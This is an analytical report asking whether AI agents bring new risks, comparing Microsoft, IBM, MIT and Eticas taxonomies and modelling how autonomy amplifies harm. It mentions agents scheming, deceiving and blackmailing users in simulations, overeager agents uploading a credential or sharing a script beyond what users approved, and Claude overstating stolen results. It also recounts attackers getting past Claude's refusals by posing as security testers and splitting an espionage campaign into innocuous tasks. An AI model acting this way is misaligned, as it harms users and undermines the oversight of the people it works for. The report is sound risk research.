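- It can take needless actions, or repeat the same one without getting anywhere.
- Attackers can corrupt the tools, databases or other agents that it relies on.
- It can send a tool the wrong request, which IBM calls function-calling hallucination.
- It can pass confidential information to other tools or agents.
- Its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, because the tools or resources it used have since changed or disappeared.

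The atlas broadly follows the white paper. In its July version, IBM tags needless actions, attacks on external resources and function-calling hallucination as "specific to agentic AI". At least 13 of the 22 entries carry the tag "amplified by agentic AI":

- On what agents do, the amplified entries are misaligned actions, discriminatory actions, biased changes to data, and sharing confidential information with users.
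- On attackers and users, they are unauthorized use, exploited trust, and relying on agents too much or too little.
- On managing agents, they are accountability, legal compliance and maintenance.
- On society, they are the effects on jobs, on the environment and on people's ability to make their own choices.

IBM treats most agent risks as worse versions of older ones, although its paper on the atlas says that agentic AI "introduces new risks". The risks it lists as amplified include some of the most alarming, such as misaligned actions. According to *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, a page in IBM's online atlas, these include agents scheming or using deception to achieve a goal.

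IBM reclassified one entry. In March the board called biased changes to data a new risk because the bias came from a specific action by the agent. In July the atlas described the risk in almost the same words but tagged it amplified. Both labels are defensible. People were training models on biased data long before agents, but a model that only answers questions can't alter a company's records to make them more biased. IBM seems to have classified the risk first by its mechanism and then by its result.

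IBM has also separated new risks from old in a third way. *Agentic AI* (Dalen, 2025), a set of slides by an IBM executive, describes new risks as "intrinsic to agentic AI" and amplified ones as known areas that agents intensify. Its new risks include biased data, as in the white paper, and "unsupervised autonomy". But acting with little supervision is a large part of what makes something an agent, so the reader learns from this entry only that agents are new.

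Needless actions are also a doubtful example of a new risk. Programs have always been able to get stuck in loops, so the risk is new only compared with a model that answers once and stops. The case for calling it new is even weaker when judged by whether it needs a new remedy. To catch an agent in a loop, IBM's consultants track how long a task has taken, how much text the model has processed and how many attempts have failed. Timers and counters like these are the ordinary way to stop a runaway program.

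### Where Microsoft and IBM disagree

Microsoft's "existing" and IBM's "amplified" mean nearly the same thing, since Microsoft's existing failures are ones that agents make more important. Microsoft's "novel" likewise corresponds to IBM's "specific". The table matches six problems that appear on both lists. The matches are approximate because the companies described the problems separately and at different levels of detail.

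| Problem | Label from Bryan and colleagues | Label from IBM |
|---|---|---|
| People depend too much on agents | Novel (organizational knowledge loss) | Amplified (over- or under-reliance) |
| An agent pursues its goal at people's expense | Novel (prioritization leading to user safety issues) | Amplified (misaligned actions) |
| An agent treats some people worse than others | Novel (harms of allocation) | Amplified (discriminatory actions) |
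| An attacker takes control of an agent | Novel (agent compromise) | Amplified (unauthorized use) |
| An agent acts on something it made up | Existing (hallucinations) | Specific (function-calling hallucination) |
| An attacker corrupts a tool that an agent uses | Existing (tool compromise) | Specific (attack on external resources) |

The companies agree on some points, such as treating the difficulty of holding someone accountable for an agent's actions as an old problem that agents make worse. But not all six conflicts concern minor entries, and each company calls some risks new that the other calls old, so the conflicts don't simply reflect one company's greater readiness to call risks new.

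The choice of baseline explains little of the disagreement over which risks are new. Microsoft compares agents with generative AI that has no agents in it, and IBM compares them with foundation models, which is much the same baseline. The companies also agree on how the failures happen. Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft say that an agent may put its objective ahead of safety because of the autonomy people have given it, and they call this failure novel. IBM lists misaligned actions because agents are autonomous, but it calls the risk amplified.

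IBM and Microsoft differ mostly in how broadly they define the category. IBM has one broad entry for trusting agents too much, and "amplified" is the natural label because people trusted chatbots too much as well. Microsoft has a separate category for the part of overreliance in which a whole organisation forgets how to do something, and a category that narrow is easier to call novel.

The companies did the reverse with hallucination. Microsoft kept a single broad category, although its scenario involves an agent that runs a laboratory experiment, invents a melting point that is too high, and damages the equipment when it heats the material. IBM kept general hallucination under generative AI and made a separate entry for false requests to tools. If Microsoft had split the category and IBM had not, their labels would presumably have been swapped too.

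The classification of corrupted tools is harder to explain. Microsoft reasons that agents raise the stakes of an attack that was already possible. IBM says that agents can act, have access to more resources and choose among them freely, which sounds like the same reasoning. IBM also has an older entry, the indirect instructions attack, in which a model follows commands hidden in a website, and tags it as specific to generative AI. An attack that plants commands on a web page an agent consults could fall under both entries, in which case IBM would have called it new both when models began to read web pages and when agents did.

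Other catalogues avoid some of these conflicts by comparing agents with systems less like them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for AI auditors, gives agents their own category because they create "risk profiles absent from passive prediction systems". Its examples include an agent that reads too much into an instruction and deletes things, and one that acts too fast for anyone to check each decision. Almost everything an agent does is new compared with a program that only predicts, say, whether a borrower will repay. The term "risk profiles" is also cautious, because a profile can be new even when every risk in it is familiar. Most researchers seem to be closer to IBM's position. According to *The Perils of Agency*, the interview study with developers, researchers generally present the risks of agents as extensions of those of generative AI.

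### Separating the cause from the harm

*AgentDoG* doesn't label risks as new or old. It classifies each risk along three independent dimensions: its source, its failure mode and the resulting real-world harm. It argues that earlier lists mixed these up and tended to name dangers one by one, without a principle for deciding what was missing, and so left gaps, especially where agents use tools.

Everything on Microsoft's list is supposed to be a failure mode, but agent injection is something an attacker does, hallucination is a way in which the system goes wrong, and organizational knowledge loss is an injury to the company. Sorting some of its entries by *AgentDoG*'s method makes it easier to see what the word "novel" applies to:

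| Microsoft's entry | Source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent injection (novel) | An attacker adds ten agents | The group reaches the decision the attacker wants | Whatever the bad decision costs |
| Harms of allocation (novel) | The model is biased and nobody set priorities | The agent favours staff in one country | Other staff get inconvenient hours |
| Prioritization (novel) | The agent has a goal and too few safety limits | It runs a dangerous experiment with people in the room | People breathe in a toxic substance |
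| Hallucinations (existing) | The model invents a fact | The agent overheats a material | The laboratory loses equipment |

Only the two middle columns contain anything unfamiliar. Rigging a vote among programs would have made little sense a few decades ago, but a bad decision harms a company just as much however the vote was rigged. Breathing in toxic substances at work is also a familiar harm, which people have suffered for centuries.

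The familiar harms in these four entries are probably not a coincidence, because the harms listed in the follow-up to *AgentDoG* and the effects on Microsoft's own list are familiar too. Bryan and colleagues name eight effects that the failures in their taxonomy can have. Some mention agents, such as an agent's "misalignment" or its being knocked out of service, but these describe the state of the system and harm people only through what follows. The effects that describe a loss to people are physical or psychological harm, lost knowledge and lost trust. All six novel security failures have the same six possible effects from this list, so the damage they can do doesn't distinguish them from one another.

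IBM's labels also suggest that agents bring new causes but old harms, though IBM didn't set out to show this. The four entries under societal impacts in its white paper describe most clearly what people could lose: jobs, a liveable environment, the ability to think and choose for themselves, and their self-worth, if they come to believe that an agent does their job better. IBM calls all four amplified. Five of its six new entries are things that attackers or agents do, and the sixth is a difficulty for whoever has to investigate.

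Microsoft does use "novel" for two entries that name a loss, unfair allocation and organizational knowledge loss, but these two fit its own definition worst. Bryan and colleagues class the least familiar injury in Microsoft's taxonomy as existing. In this example, a vulnerable user talks to a personalized agent every day and falls in love with it. The company then changes the agent's design, which wipes out the personality the user knew, and the user grieves. This loss is not much like a bereavement or the end of a television series, and if any harm on these lists is new in itself, this is a decent candidate. Classing it as existing is still correct by their definition, because the harm requires only memory and conversation, and a chatbot can have both.

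## What is left over when agent risks are mapped onto general catalogues?

Microsoft and IBM each decided which entries on their own lists were new. Mapping checks such labels against somebody else's list. A researcher takes each agent risk, looks for an entry that covers it in a general catalogue of AI risks, and records the risks that have no match. If agents bring new risks, some should be left over.

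### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains, is a natural catalogue to use. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 published frameworks. The group records each risk as its source described it, so the same risk can appear several times in different words. The group then classifies the risks in two ways.

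The causal taxonomy classifies a risk by what causes it (a human, an AI system or something else), whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. When the insurer's agent deleted old claims to make room for new ones, an AI system caused the loss after deployment. Intent is harder to code, because the taxonomy counts a risk as intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The agent deleted the claims in pursuit of its goal, but the insurer didn't expect it to, and the definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. A coder who can't decide may choose "Other", which is available for all three factors. Any risk described in enough detail therefore fits somewhere, so the taxonomy can't show whether agents have brought anything new.

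The domain taxonomy is more useful for this purpose because it sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, give the share of risks in each domain for an updated edition covering 65 frameworks:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | One of its subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% | Exposure to toxic content |
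| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | 19% | Governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | Multi-agent risks |

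Slattery and colleagues adapted these categories from a 2022 list of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. They placed as many risks as they could in these areas. When some didn't fit, they changed the categories or added new ones and tried again.

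The risks that most often failed to fit the 2022 list were safety failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition or poor governance among those who build and regulate them. None of these was new in 2022. A risk can be left over simply because nobody writing the list was thinking about it. For example, people had been attacking computer systems for decades, but the list presumably had no place for attacks because it was about what language models do to people.

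By March 2025, Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,612 risks and placed 1,409 of them in their domain taxonomy. They don't break down the other 203 by reason, but they do explain a similar shortfall in their causal taxonomy, where 135 risks came with too little information and 87 didn't meet their definition of a risk. If the 203 were left out for similar reasons, they aren't evidence for or against new kinds of harm.

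### A subdomain for multi-agent risks

The subdomain for multi-agent risks covers harm from interactions between AI systems, such as conflict, collusion, or a failure that spreads from one system to others. Slattery and colleagues most likely added it for Version 3 of the repository, in April 2025. That release included a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, and outside researchers. *New Report*, the foundation's announcement of that report, describes these risks as "distinct from those posed by single agents or by less advanced AI technologies" and names three main ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. MIT's definition of the subdomain includes conflict and collusion.

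In the edition with 65 frameworks, the subdomain holds about 3% of the risks but appears in only 5% of the documents. That is roughly 40 risks from about three documents, which suggests that Slattery and colleagues were responding to one or two detailed reports rather than to a widespread concern in the literature.

The addition is still some evidence for novelty. Under their method, they add a category only when the existing ones can't accommodate a risk, so they must have thought that conflict between AI systems didn't fit the earlier scheme, which mostly described what one AI system does to people or what people do with it. But attacks on AI systems had also needed a new category, though such attacks were not new. The new subdomain shows that the earlier scheme left out relations between AI systems, but it can't show whether these relations are a new source of harm or one that the earlier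 frameworks had missed.

The repository still has no subdomain for agents that work alone, though it has added more research on agents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), Version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025, but the number of subdomains stayed at 24. One of the new frameworks concerns AI agents that run scientific experiments on their own, and another includes risks from language models that act as agents.

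This could support the view that agents mostly amplify known risks, but the number of subdomains can stay the same while their definitions grow. For example, coders could widen "lack of capability or robustness" to include an agent that takes a needless action, without adding a category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative said in *Repository Updates* (2024) that it intended to report changes in its definitions whenever new frameworks led to them. A full record of those changes would be better evidence than the number of subdomains.

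### IBM's developers and IBM's atlas

*The Perils of Agency*, the interview study with developers, includes a small mapping exercise. All 35 participants worked at IBM, in different product teams. The interviewers sorted the developers' concerns using IBM's risk atlas as a baseline. They identified ten agentic risks and judged that the atlas did not fully capture three of them:

| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) | Fully captured by the atlas? |
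|---|---|---|
| Model inaccuracy | 19 | Yes |
| Unexplainable and untraceable actions | 16 | Yes |
| Sharing confidential information | 14 | Yes |
| Attacks on the agent's resources | 10 | Yes |
| Violation of the agent's policies | 8 | No |
| Poor reproducibility | 8 | Yes |
| Unclear accountability | 8 | Yes |
| Compounding errors | 7 | No |
| Compounding latency | 4 | No |
| Unauthorized use | 3 | Yes |

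Three of the ten agent risks are left over, but none of them looks very new. Policy violation means that an agent breaks the rules its developers have set, usually in a written prompt. One developer complained that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". But the atlas already has an entry for misaligned actions, which covers actions out of line with "guidelines and policies". That entry seems to cover policy violation, though the interviewers may have thought a company's access rules were too different from the ethical guidelines it also mentions.

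Compounding errors are mistakes that build up as work passes between models, tools and other agents. As one developer put it, "multiple agents, so multiple points of failure". The interviewers say that errors in generative AI aren't new, but that developers thought agents made them more intense and more frequent. By most definitions that is an amplified risk. Compounding latency is delay that builds up in the same way, since each extra tool or step can add to the response time. This happens in any layered software, and a slow answer usually does little harm.

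The seven captured risks aren't necessarily old, either. IBM's atlas already had a category for agents, so a match may show only that IBM identified the risk first. For example, attacks on the agent's resources matched an entry that IBM tags as specific to agentic AI. The exercise measures how complete the atlas is, and the interviewers would have needed a catalogue from before agents to measure novelty.

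The study's design also made a close match likely. Before the interviews, the developers filled in a questionnaire that asked them to rate the relevance of agentic risks taken from the same atlas, so its vocabulary was fresh in their minds when they discussed their concerns. The developers and the three people who coded the interviews all worked for IBM, which publishes the atlas. To guard against bias, the coders developed their categories in discussion with colleagues from outside IBM. But they divided most of the transcripts among themselves and settled disagreements by talking, and the study doesn't report how often they agreed. The comparison with the atlas appears in a footnote that doesn't explain how the interviewers decided whether a risk was "fully captured".

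Ten risks may also be too few. Developers talked mostly about threats to their product and much less about wider effects such as lost jobs, so mapping the risks they named would not reveal a new harm that nobody mentioned.

### Thin coverage in the Eticas comparison

Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, has made a much larger comparison. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* compares the firm's own categories with 18 outside frameworks, including Version 4 of the MIT repository. Eticas divides its agentic AI category into two groups of risks, one about autonomous actions and tools and the other about systems of several agents. For each framework, its auditors recorded a close or exact match, a weaker match, or none.

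The agentic AI category has a close match in five of the 18 frameworks. Three of these were written for agents, and the other two are IBM's atlas and AIR 2024, a list of risks compiled from government regulations and company policies. The category has only weaker matches in the European Union's AI Act and in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency, NIST, and no match in the remaining 11. Bias and privacy each have close matches in 12 frameworks.

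Eticas calls this a "structural governance gap" and attributes it to timing. Regulators and standards bodies take years to agree on a text, and the binding frameworks were finished before or just as agents came into wide use. The explanation is plausible and matters to an auditor choosing which standards to check an agent against.

But limited coverage is weak evidence that the risks are new. Pollution is not a new harm, yet by the same count environmental impact has close matches in only four frameworks, one fewer than agentic AI, because most of the frameworks weren't written to address it.

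Some of the individual results are also doubtful. Eticas records no match of any kind between agentic AI and the MIT repository. Yet its definition of multi-agent risks mentions conflicting objectives and cascading failures, and MIT's subdomain for those risks mentions conflict and cascading failures. This looks like at least a weak match and probably a close one. Eticas also writes that only IBM's atlas and the frameworks built for agents cover agentic AI directly, and that all of them date from 2025 or later. But its own table lists AIR 2024 as a close match. If the table is right, a catalogue based on ordinary rules about AI already covered some agent risks.

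Eticas marks a whole category as a close match if even one of its subcategories has a close match, so the comparison doesn't show how many agent risks have a counterpart. Eticas's auditors made the matches by hand, and the firm describes them as tentative.

Eticas also ran one comparison in the opposite direction, checking whether its own taxonomy covered the 12 risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. It covered seven directly, four partially, and intellectual property not at all. The risk left over here is an old one, since copyright and patents long predate AI. Eticas left it out because the taxonomy is meant for auditing systems, and an audit can't settle who owns a work.

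The firm says it prefers "named gaps over weak matches". That is a good policy for auditors, who need to know when to look elsewhere, but a strict mapper will find more left over than a lenient one working from the same two lists.

### Placing Microsoft's ten novel failures

Microsoft's list allows a more direct test because Bryan and colleagues labelled ten of its failure modes novel. The table below places each of the ten in one of MIT's subdomains. This mapping is an illustration, not a published finding, and its verdicts rest on a single reading of the definitions.

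A fit is good if the subdomain's definition describes what goes wrong. It is forced if the definition covers the failure only through a vague phrase or by stretching its usual meaning. A failure has no fit if no definition covers it even loosely. The last column shows the fit with the multi-agent subdomain removed.

| Novel failure mode | MIT subdomain | Fit | Fit without the multi-agent subdomain |
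|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Good | Good |
| Agent provisioning poisoning | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Good | Good |
| Agent injection | Multi-agent risks | Good | Forced |
| Agent impersonation | Multi-agent risks | Good | Forced |
| Agent flow manipulation | Multi-agent risks | Good | Forced |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Multi-agent risks | Good | Forced |
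| Intra-agent RAI issues | Exposure to toxic content | Good | Good |
| Harms of allocation | Unequal performance across groups | Good | Good |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Forced | Forced |
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | AI pursuing its own goals | Forced | Forced |

With all 24 subdomains, eight of the ten agent risks fit well and two are forced. Without the multi-agent subdomain, four fit well and six are forced. No risk is left over in either case. The four risks that no longer fit well would have to go under security vulnerabilities and attacks. That subdomain's definition doesn't mention groups of agents, but it includes "system manipulation causing unsafe outputs or behavior", which is broad enough to cover an attacker who rigs a vote among agents.

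The two forced fits come from mismatched definitions. MIT's subdomain on lost autonomy is about people who hand over decisions and become less able to think for themselves. Microsoft's scenario is about a company that no longer knows how to do its accounts, though each employee may still think as well as before. Overreliance is an alternative category, but MIT also defines it in terms of individual users. In the prioritization case, the agent that empties a database to make room is pursuing a goal somebody gave it, so the heading "AI pursuing its own goals" fits badly. The text under that heading, however, covers any AI system that acts in conflict with human goals or values.

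Another coder could easily disagree with these verdicts. Someone who went by the text and ignored the heading would call prioritization a good fit. Someone who read the security definition generously would place all six security failures under it, and removing the multi-agent subdomain would then make no difference. A stricter coder might say that organizational knowledge loss has no fit.

The choice of catalogue matters even more than the choice of coder. Slattery and colleagues could not place attacks on AI systems, or failures of the systems themselves, in the 2022 list they started from. Six of Microsoft's ten novel failures are attacks, and a seventh, prioritization, is a failure of the system, so these seven would probably have been left over in the 2022 list, compared with none in the present one.

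The failure modes that fit well also do so for different reasons. Agent compromise belongs under security because its cause is an attack. Harms of allocation belongs under unequal performance because of its result, which is worse service for some users. MIT's subdomains cover both hazards and harms, so a failure mode can be classified by either one. Classifying it by a familiar result can hide an unfamiliar mechanism. For example, harmful messages between agents go under toxic content because a user eventually reads them, although no subdomain for toxic content was written for conversations between programs.

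### What a convincing mapping would need

How much is left over depends largely on how broad the catalogue's categories are. MIT's subdomain for systems that fail to perform reliably would cover almost any malfunction an agent could have, whereas the interviewers found no category in IBM's atlas that properly fit delays that add up. So neither a full match nor a remainder shows whether agents bring new risks. A mapping could still be useful if the people doing it made certain choices beforehand.

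People mapping agent risks would need a baseline that is older than agents and does not change. The current MIT repository is unsuitable because it keeps adding work on agents. Once it includes a report on agent risks, every risk in that report matches its own entry in the database. The 2022 list for language models would be better for comparing agents with chatbots. To compare agents with software in general, the mappers would also need an older catalogue of security and software failures, or they would again mistake ordinary attacks for new ones.

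They would also need to map causes and harms separately, because one can be new when the other is not. Eticas criticises the MIT database for listing "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" side by side, although the first is a mechanism, the second a harm and the third an organisational cause.

At least two people should then match the entries without seeing each other's answers and report how often they agreed. Ideally, neither would work for the publisher of either list. Slattery and colleagues gave each risk to one reviewer, who discussed it with the team where necessary, so there was no second set of answers to compare. Lee and colleagues measured agreement in their privacy study, but not on whether AI had created or exacerbated a risk, which is the judgement that matters most here.

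The coders should be free to answer "no match", and they should record weak matches separately from good ones. Slattery and colleagues placed each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, even when it belonged in several. This keeps a database tidy but hides how well each risk fits. Eticas's grades (close, broad, narrow and related) would preserve more of that information, provided the coders set the rules for each grade before seeing the results.

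Finally, the mappers need a baseline. If three in ten agent risks had no match in a catalogue from 2022, that alone would be weak evidence of new risks, because lists differ in wording and purpose, and a list that had nothing to do with agents might leave as many over. The same coders could map a recent list of risks for chatbots, or for AI in medical imaging, onto the same catalogue under the same rules. If agent risks were left over much more often, that would be some evidence that agents had brought something new.

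## How does autonomy make familiar harms worse?

Matching agent risks to an older catalogue shows at best whether each risk has a counterpart. It doesn't show how much worse the agent's version is, which is the main concern of people who think agents amplify known harms. One can write their case as a product of three factors:

expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful and goes uncorrected × loss per harmful action

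Suppose an insurer's model recommends 1,000 payments a day and 1% of them are wrong. Staff catch 90% of the errors, so one of the ten wrong payments goes out. If the insurer lets the same model make payments without review, all ten go out. The work no longer has to wait for staff, so the insurer might also give the model more of it, and at 10,000 payments a day, 100 are wrong. If a wrong payment costs a customer $200 on average, customers lose $200 a day with review, $2,000 without it, and $20,000 at the higher volume. The kind of harm is the same in all three cases, but more customers suffer it.

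Different properties of agents increase different factors:

| Property | Factor it increases | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works fast and in many copies | Number of actions | It makes 10,000 payments a day, and staff can review 1,000 |
| It chooses its own steps | Chance that an action is harmful | It attaches a folder that nobody told it to attach |
| Its later steps depend on earlier ones | Chance that an action is harmful | A misread policy number leads to a wrong letter and then a wrong payment |
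| It acts without approval | Chance that a harmful action goes uncorrected | The payment leaves before anyone looks at it |
| It has wide permissions | Loss per harmful action | It can delete every claim, not just one |

Autonomy doesn't always amplify harm, though. An agent that got only one payment in 1,000 wrong would do as well without review as the reviewed system does. So if reviewers catch 90% of errors, an agent working without them has to make errors a tenth as often to keep the harm per action the same. Even then, the total harm grows tenfold if the insurer gives the agent ten times the work.

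### How far have the factors moved?

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' systems. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, like writing a compiler.

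Most of these agents therefore seem to have worked under some supervision. But about 8,000 actions, 0.8% of the sample, were irreversible, and people supervised complex tasks least, where mistakes are presumably more likely. Claude did the classifying. Anthropic also couldn't see any later review inside its customers' systems, so the real level of supervision may be higher.

People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, do so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users still monitor the agent, and interrupt it in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption can't undo what the agent has already done.

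Even people who approve every action may pay little attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue" and reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably fine, so we can't tell from the 93% how many bad ones got through. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA, Singapore's regulator, worries that people may trust a system too much because it has performed reliably. If so, people may review a better agent's work less carefully. If the insurer's model improved until only 0.5% of its recommendations were wrong, but its staff relaxed and caught 80% of the errors instead of 90%, one bad payment in 1,000 would still get through.

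The number of actions and the loss per action depend partly on what tools agents have. *How are AI agents used?* tracked 177,000 tools from November 2024 to February 2026. The tools were published for the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software. The study used a language model to sort them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools, and they agreed with 81% of the model's labels.

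According to *How are AI agents used?*, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Total downloads grew 175-fold, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so most of the growth in action-tool downloads came from wider adoption of all types of tools rather than from the shift towards action. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, but the number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026.

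Download counts don't show how often agents act, because the study counts each installation once, however often the agent then uses the tool. It also treats every tool in a package as equally used. It has download figures for only 3,854 of its 19,388 packages, and many of the downloads may come from developers who were only trying a tool out. About 90% of the downloads were for software and IT work, so the figures are weak evidence about agents in hospitals or insurance offices.

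Besides tools that change things, open environments like the web, and high stakes, *How are AI agents used?* lists two other things that amplify risk: use across many kinds of work and countries, and tools written by AI. But the study counts tools and doesn't measure harm, so its data show only that exposure has grown. It also claims that agents amplify four types of harm, with stronger evidence for some than for others. It cites real incidents for misuse and mistakes. For misalignment, it cites simulations in which agents blackmailed their users, and for structural harms it relies mostly on theory.

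### Misuse: espionage with fewer people

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

The attackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Agents running on Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The attackers stepped in mainly to approve each new stage. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical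 work.

Autonomy mainly increased the number of actions the attackers could take. In one example from the report, finding and exploiting a weakness took the agent one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. An operator who spends ten minutes on an intrusion that takes the agent four hours could in principle run 24 at once. The crime was ordinary espionage, and the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. Anthropic writes that the attackers' own programming focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities".

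The agents' unreliability, however, reduced the harm. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Such errors would hurt an ordinary user, but here they hindered the attackers, who had to check Claude's results.

The case is good evidence that attackers can hand over most of the work to AI, but it doesn't show how much espionage this adds. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own models, and it doesn't estimate how many organisations the same people could have attacked without AI. Anthropic also warns that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this group was well resourced, so its success isn't evidence of what less experienced groups could do.

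### Bias: the same unfairness at more stages

The claim that agents amplify bias rests more on reasoning than on incidents. Boinodiris and Parker, in *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, write that agents could "magnify the impact of biased data or algorithms". They list possible uses for IBM's customers, including agents that judge creditworthiness, tailor loan offers and manage high-risk accounts, but cite no study of agents doing any of this unfairly. Microsoft's example of a calendar agent that favours American staff is hypothetical.

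Suppose 500 people from a disadvantaged group apply to a lender each month, and a biased model wrongly recommends rejecting 4% of them, or 20 people. If loan officers overturn half of these recommendations, 10 people are still wrongly rejected. If an agent decides alone, all 20 are. An agent that also sets loan terms and collects late payments can apply the same bias at each stage. If the bias cuts the group's chance of a good outcome by 5% at each of three stages, the group's chance of a good outcome at all three falls by about 14%.

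JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* lists biased decision-making among the "new risks" of agents, but in this example the bias was in the model before anyone turned it into an agent.

The expected-harm formula also leaves out who suffers. It counts 20 random errors the same as 20 errors that all fall on one group, though most people would think the second case worse. An applicant whom a loan officer rejects unfairly can try another lender, where a different person decides. *How are AI agents used?* notes that agents' decisions are often more alike than people's because of their similar training, so if both lenders use agents, the second may make the same mistake as the first. However, loan officers can be biased too, and where they are more biased than the model, replacing them with it would reduce the harm.

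### Privacy loss: disclosure along the way

An agent can disclose data while doing what someone asked. According to Anthropic, one of its agents uploaded an engineer's authentication token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to share a script through an outside website to get help with debugging, although the user might have considered the script confidential. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Attackers can also cause disclosures through prompt injection, but nobody attacked these agents.

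Neither case involved a confirmed loss. The token stayed inside the company, so that failure may have harmed nobody. *How are AI agents used?* cites more serious mistakes, in which agents in real use exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. These mistakes illustrate the loss-per-action factor, since a clerk who puts a letter in the wrong envelope exposes one patient. But companies leaked databases of that size before they had agents, usually because someone left the database open or a hacker broke in.

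Longer tasks also increase the risk because they involve more actions, even if each action is no more likely to cause harm. Suppose one tool call in 10,000 discloses something it shouldn't. A task with five calls then has a 0.05% chance of such a disclosure, and a task with 200 calls has a chance of about 2%.

### Error: what happens over a hundred steps

Small chances of error also add up over many steps. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's prediction that agents will compound the unreliability of current AI because humans will find it harder to intervene before a failure does harm.

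The usual calculation starts with the probability p that an agent gets a single step right. If no step affects any other, the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 90% chance of a faultless run over 10 steps, just under 50% over 69 steps, and about 37% over 100 steps. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

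*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to the length of a task, measured by how long it would take a human. If the agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length and so has a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes (60 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5).

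The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions are doubtful. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work over many steps, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' errors are independent of each other, using 2,416 programming and computer-use runs in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. In the programming runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% wrong after an incorrect one. In the computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one mistake makes the next far more likely. Some of the gap could instead come from hard tasks, where an agent gets many steps wrong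 for the same underlying reason. The percentages show that errors cluster, but they can't separate these two explanations.

Because errors cluster, a calculation that treats steps as independent underestimates how often an agent completes a run without a mistake. Suppose an agent takes 28 steps, the average for the programming runs, and has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step until it makes a mistake. Its chance of a faultless run is about 43%. If 40.4% of the steps after a wrong step are also wrong, then over a very long task about 4.8% of its steps would be wrong. Someone who knew only that average and assumed independence would calculate 0.952^28 and predict a faultless run only 25% of the time. Clustering concentrates the errors in fewer, worse runs. *The Horizon Gap* likewise describes outcomes as either "fine, or catastrophically derailed", and says researchers can't yet reliably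 predict what tips a run from one to the other.

The other assumption fails because some agents recover from their mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The rate was 72% for programming agents and 19% for computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since programming agents can learn from failed tests that they made a mistake they hadn't noticed.

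If r is the chance of recovering after a first mistake, the chance of success is p^n + (1 − p^n) × r. This makes a large difference to the agent with a 37% chance of a faultless run over 100 steps:

| Chance of recovery after a first mistake | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 19% (computer use) | 49% |
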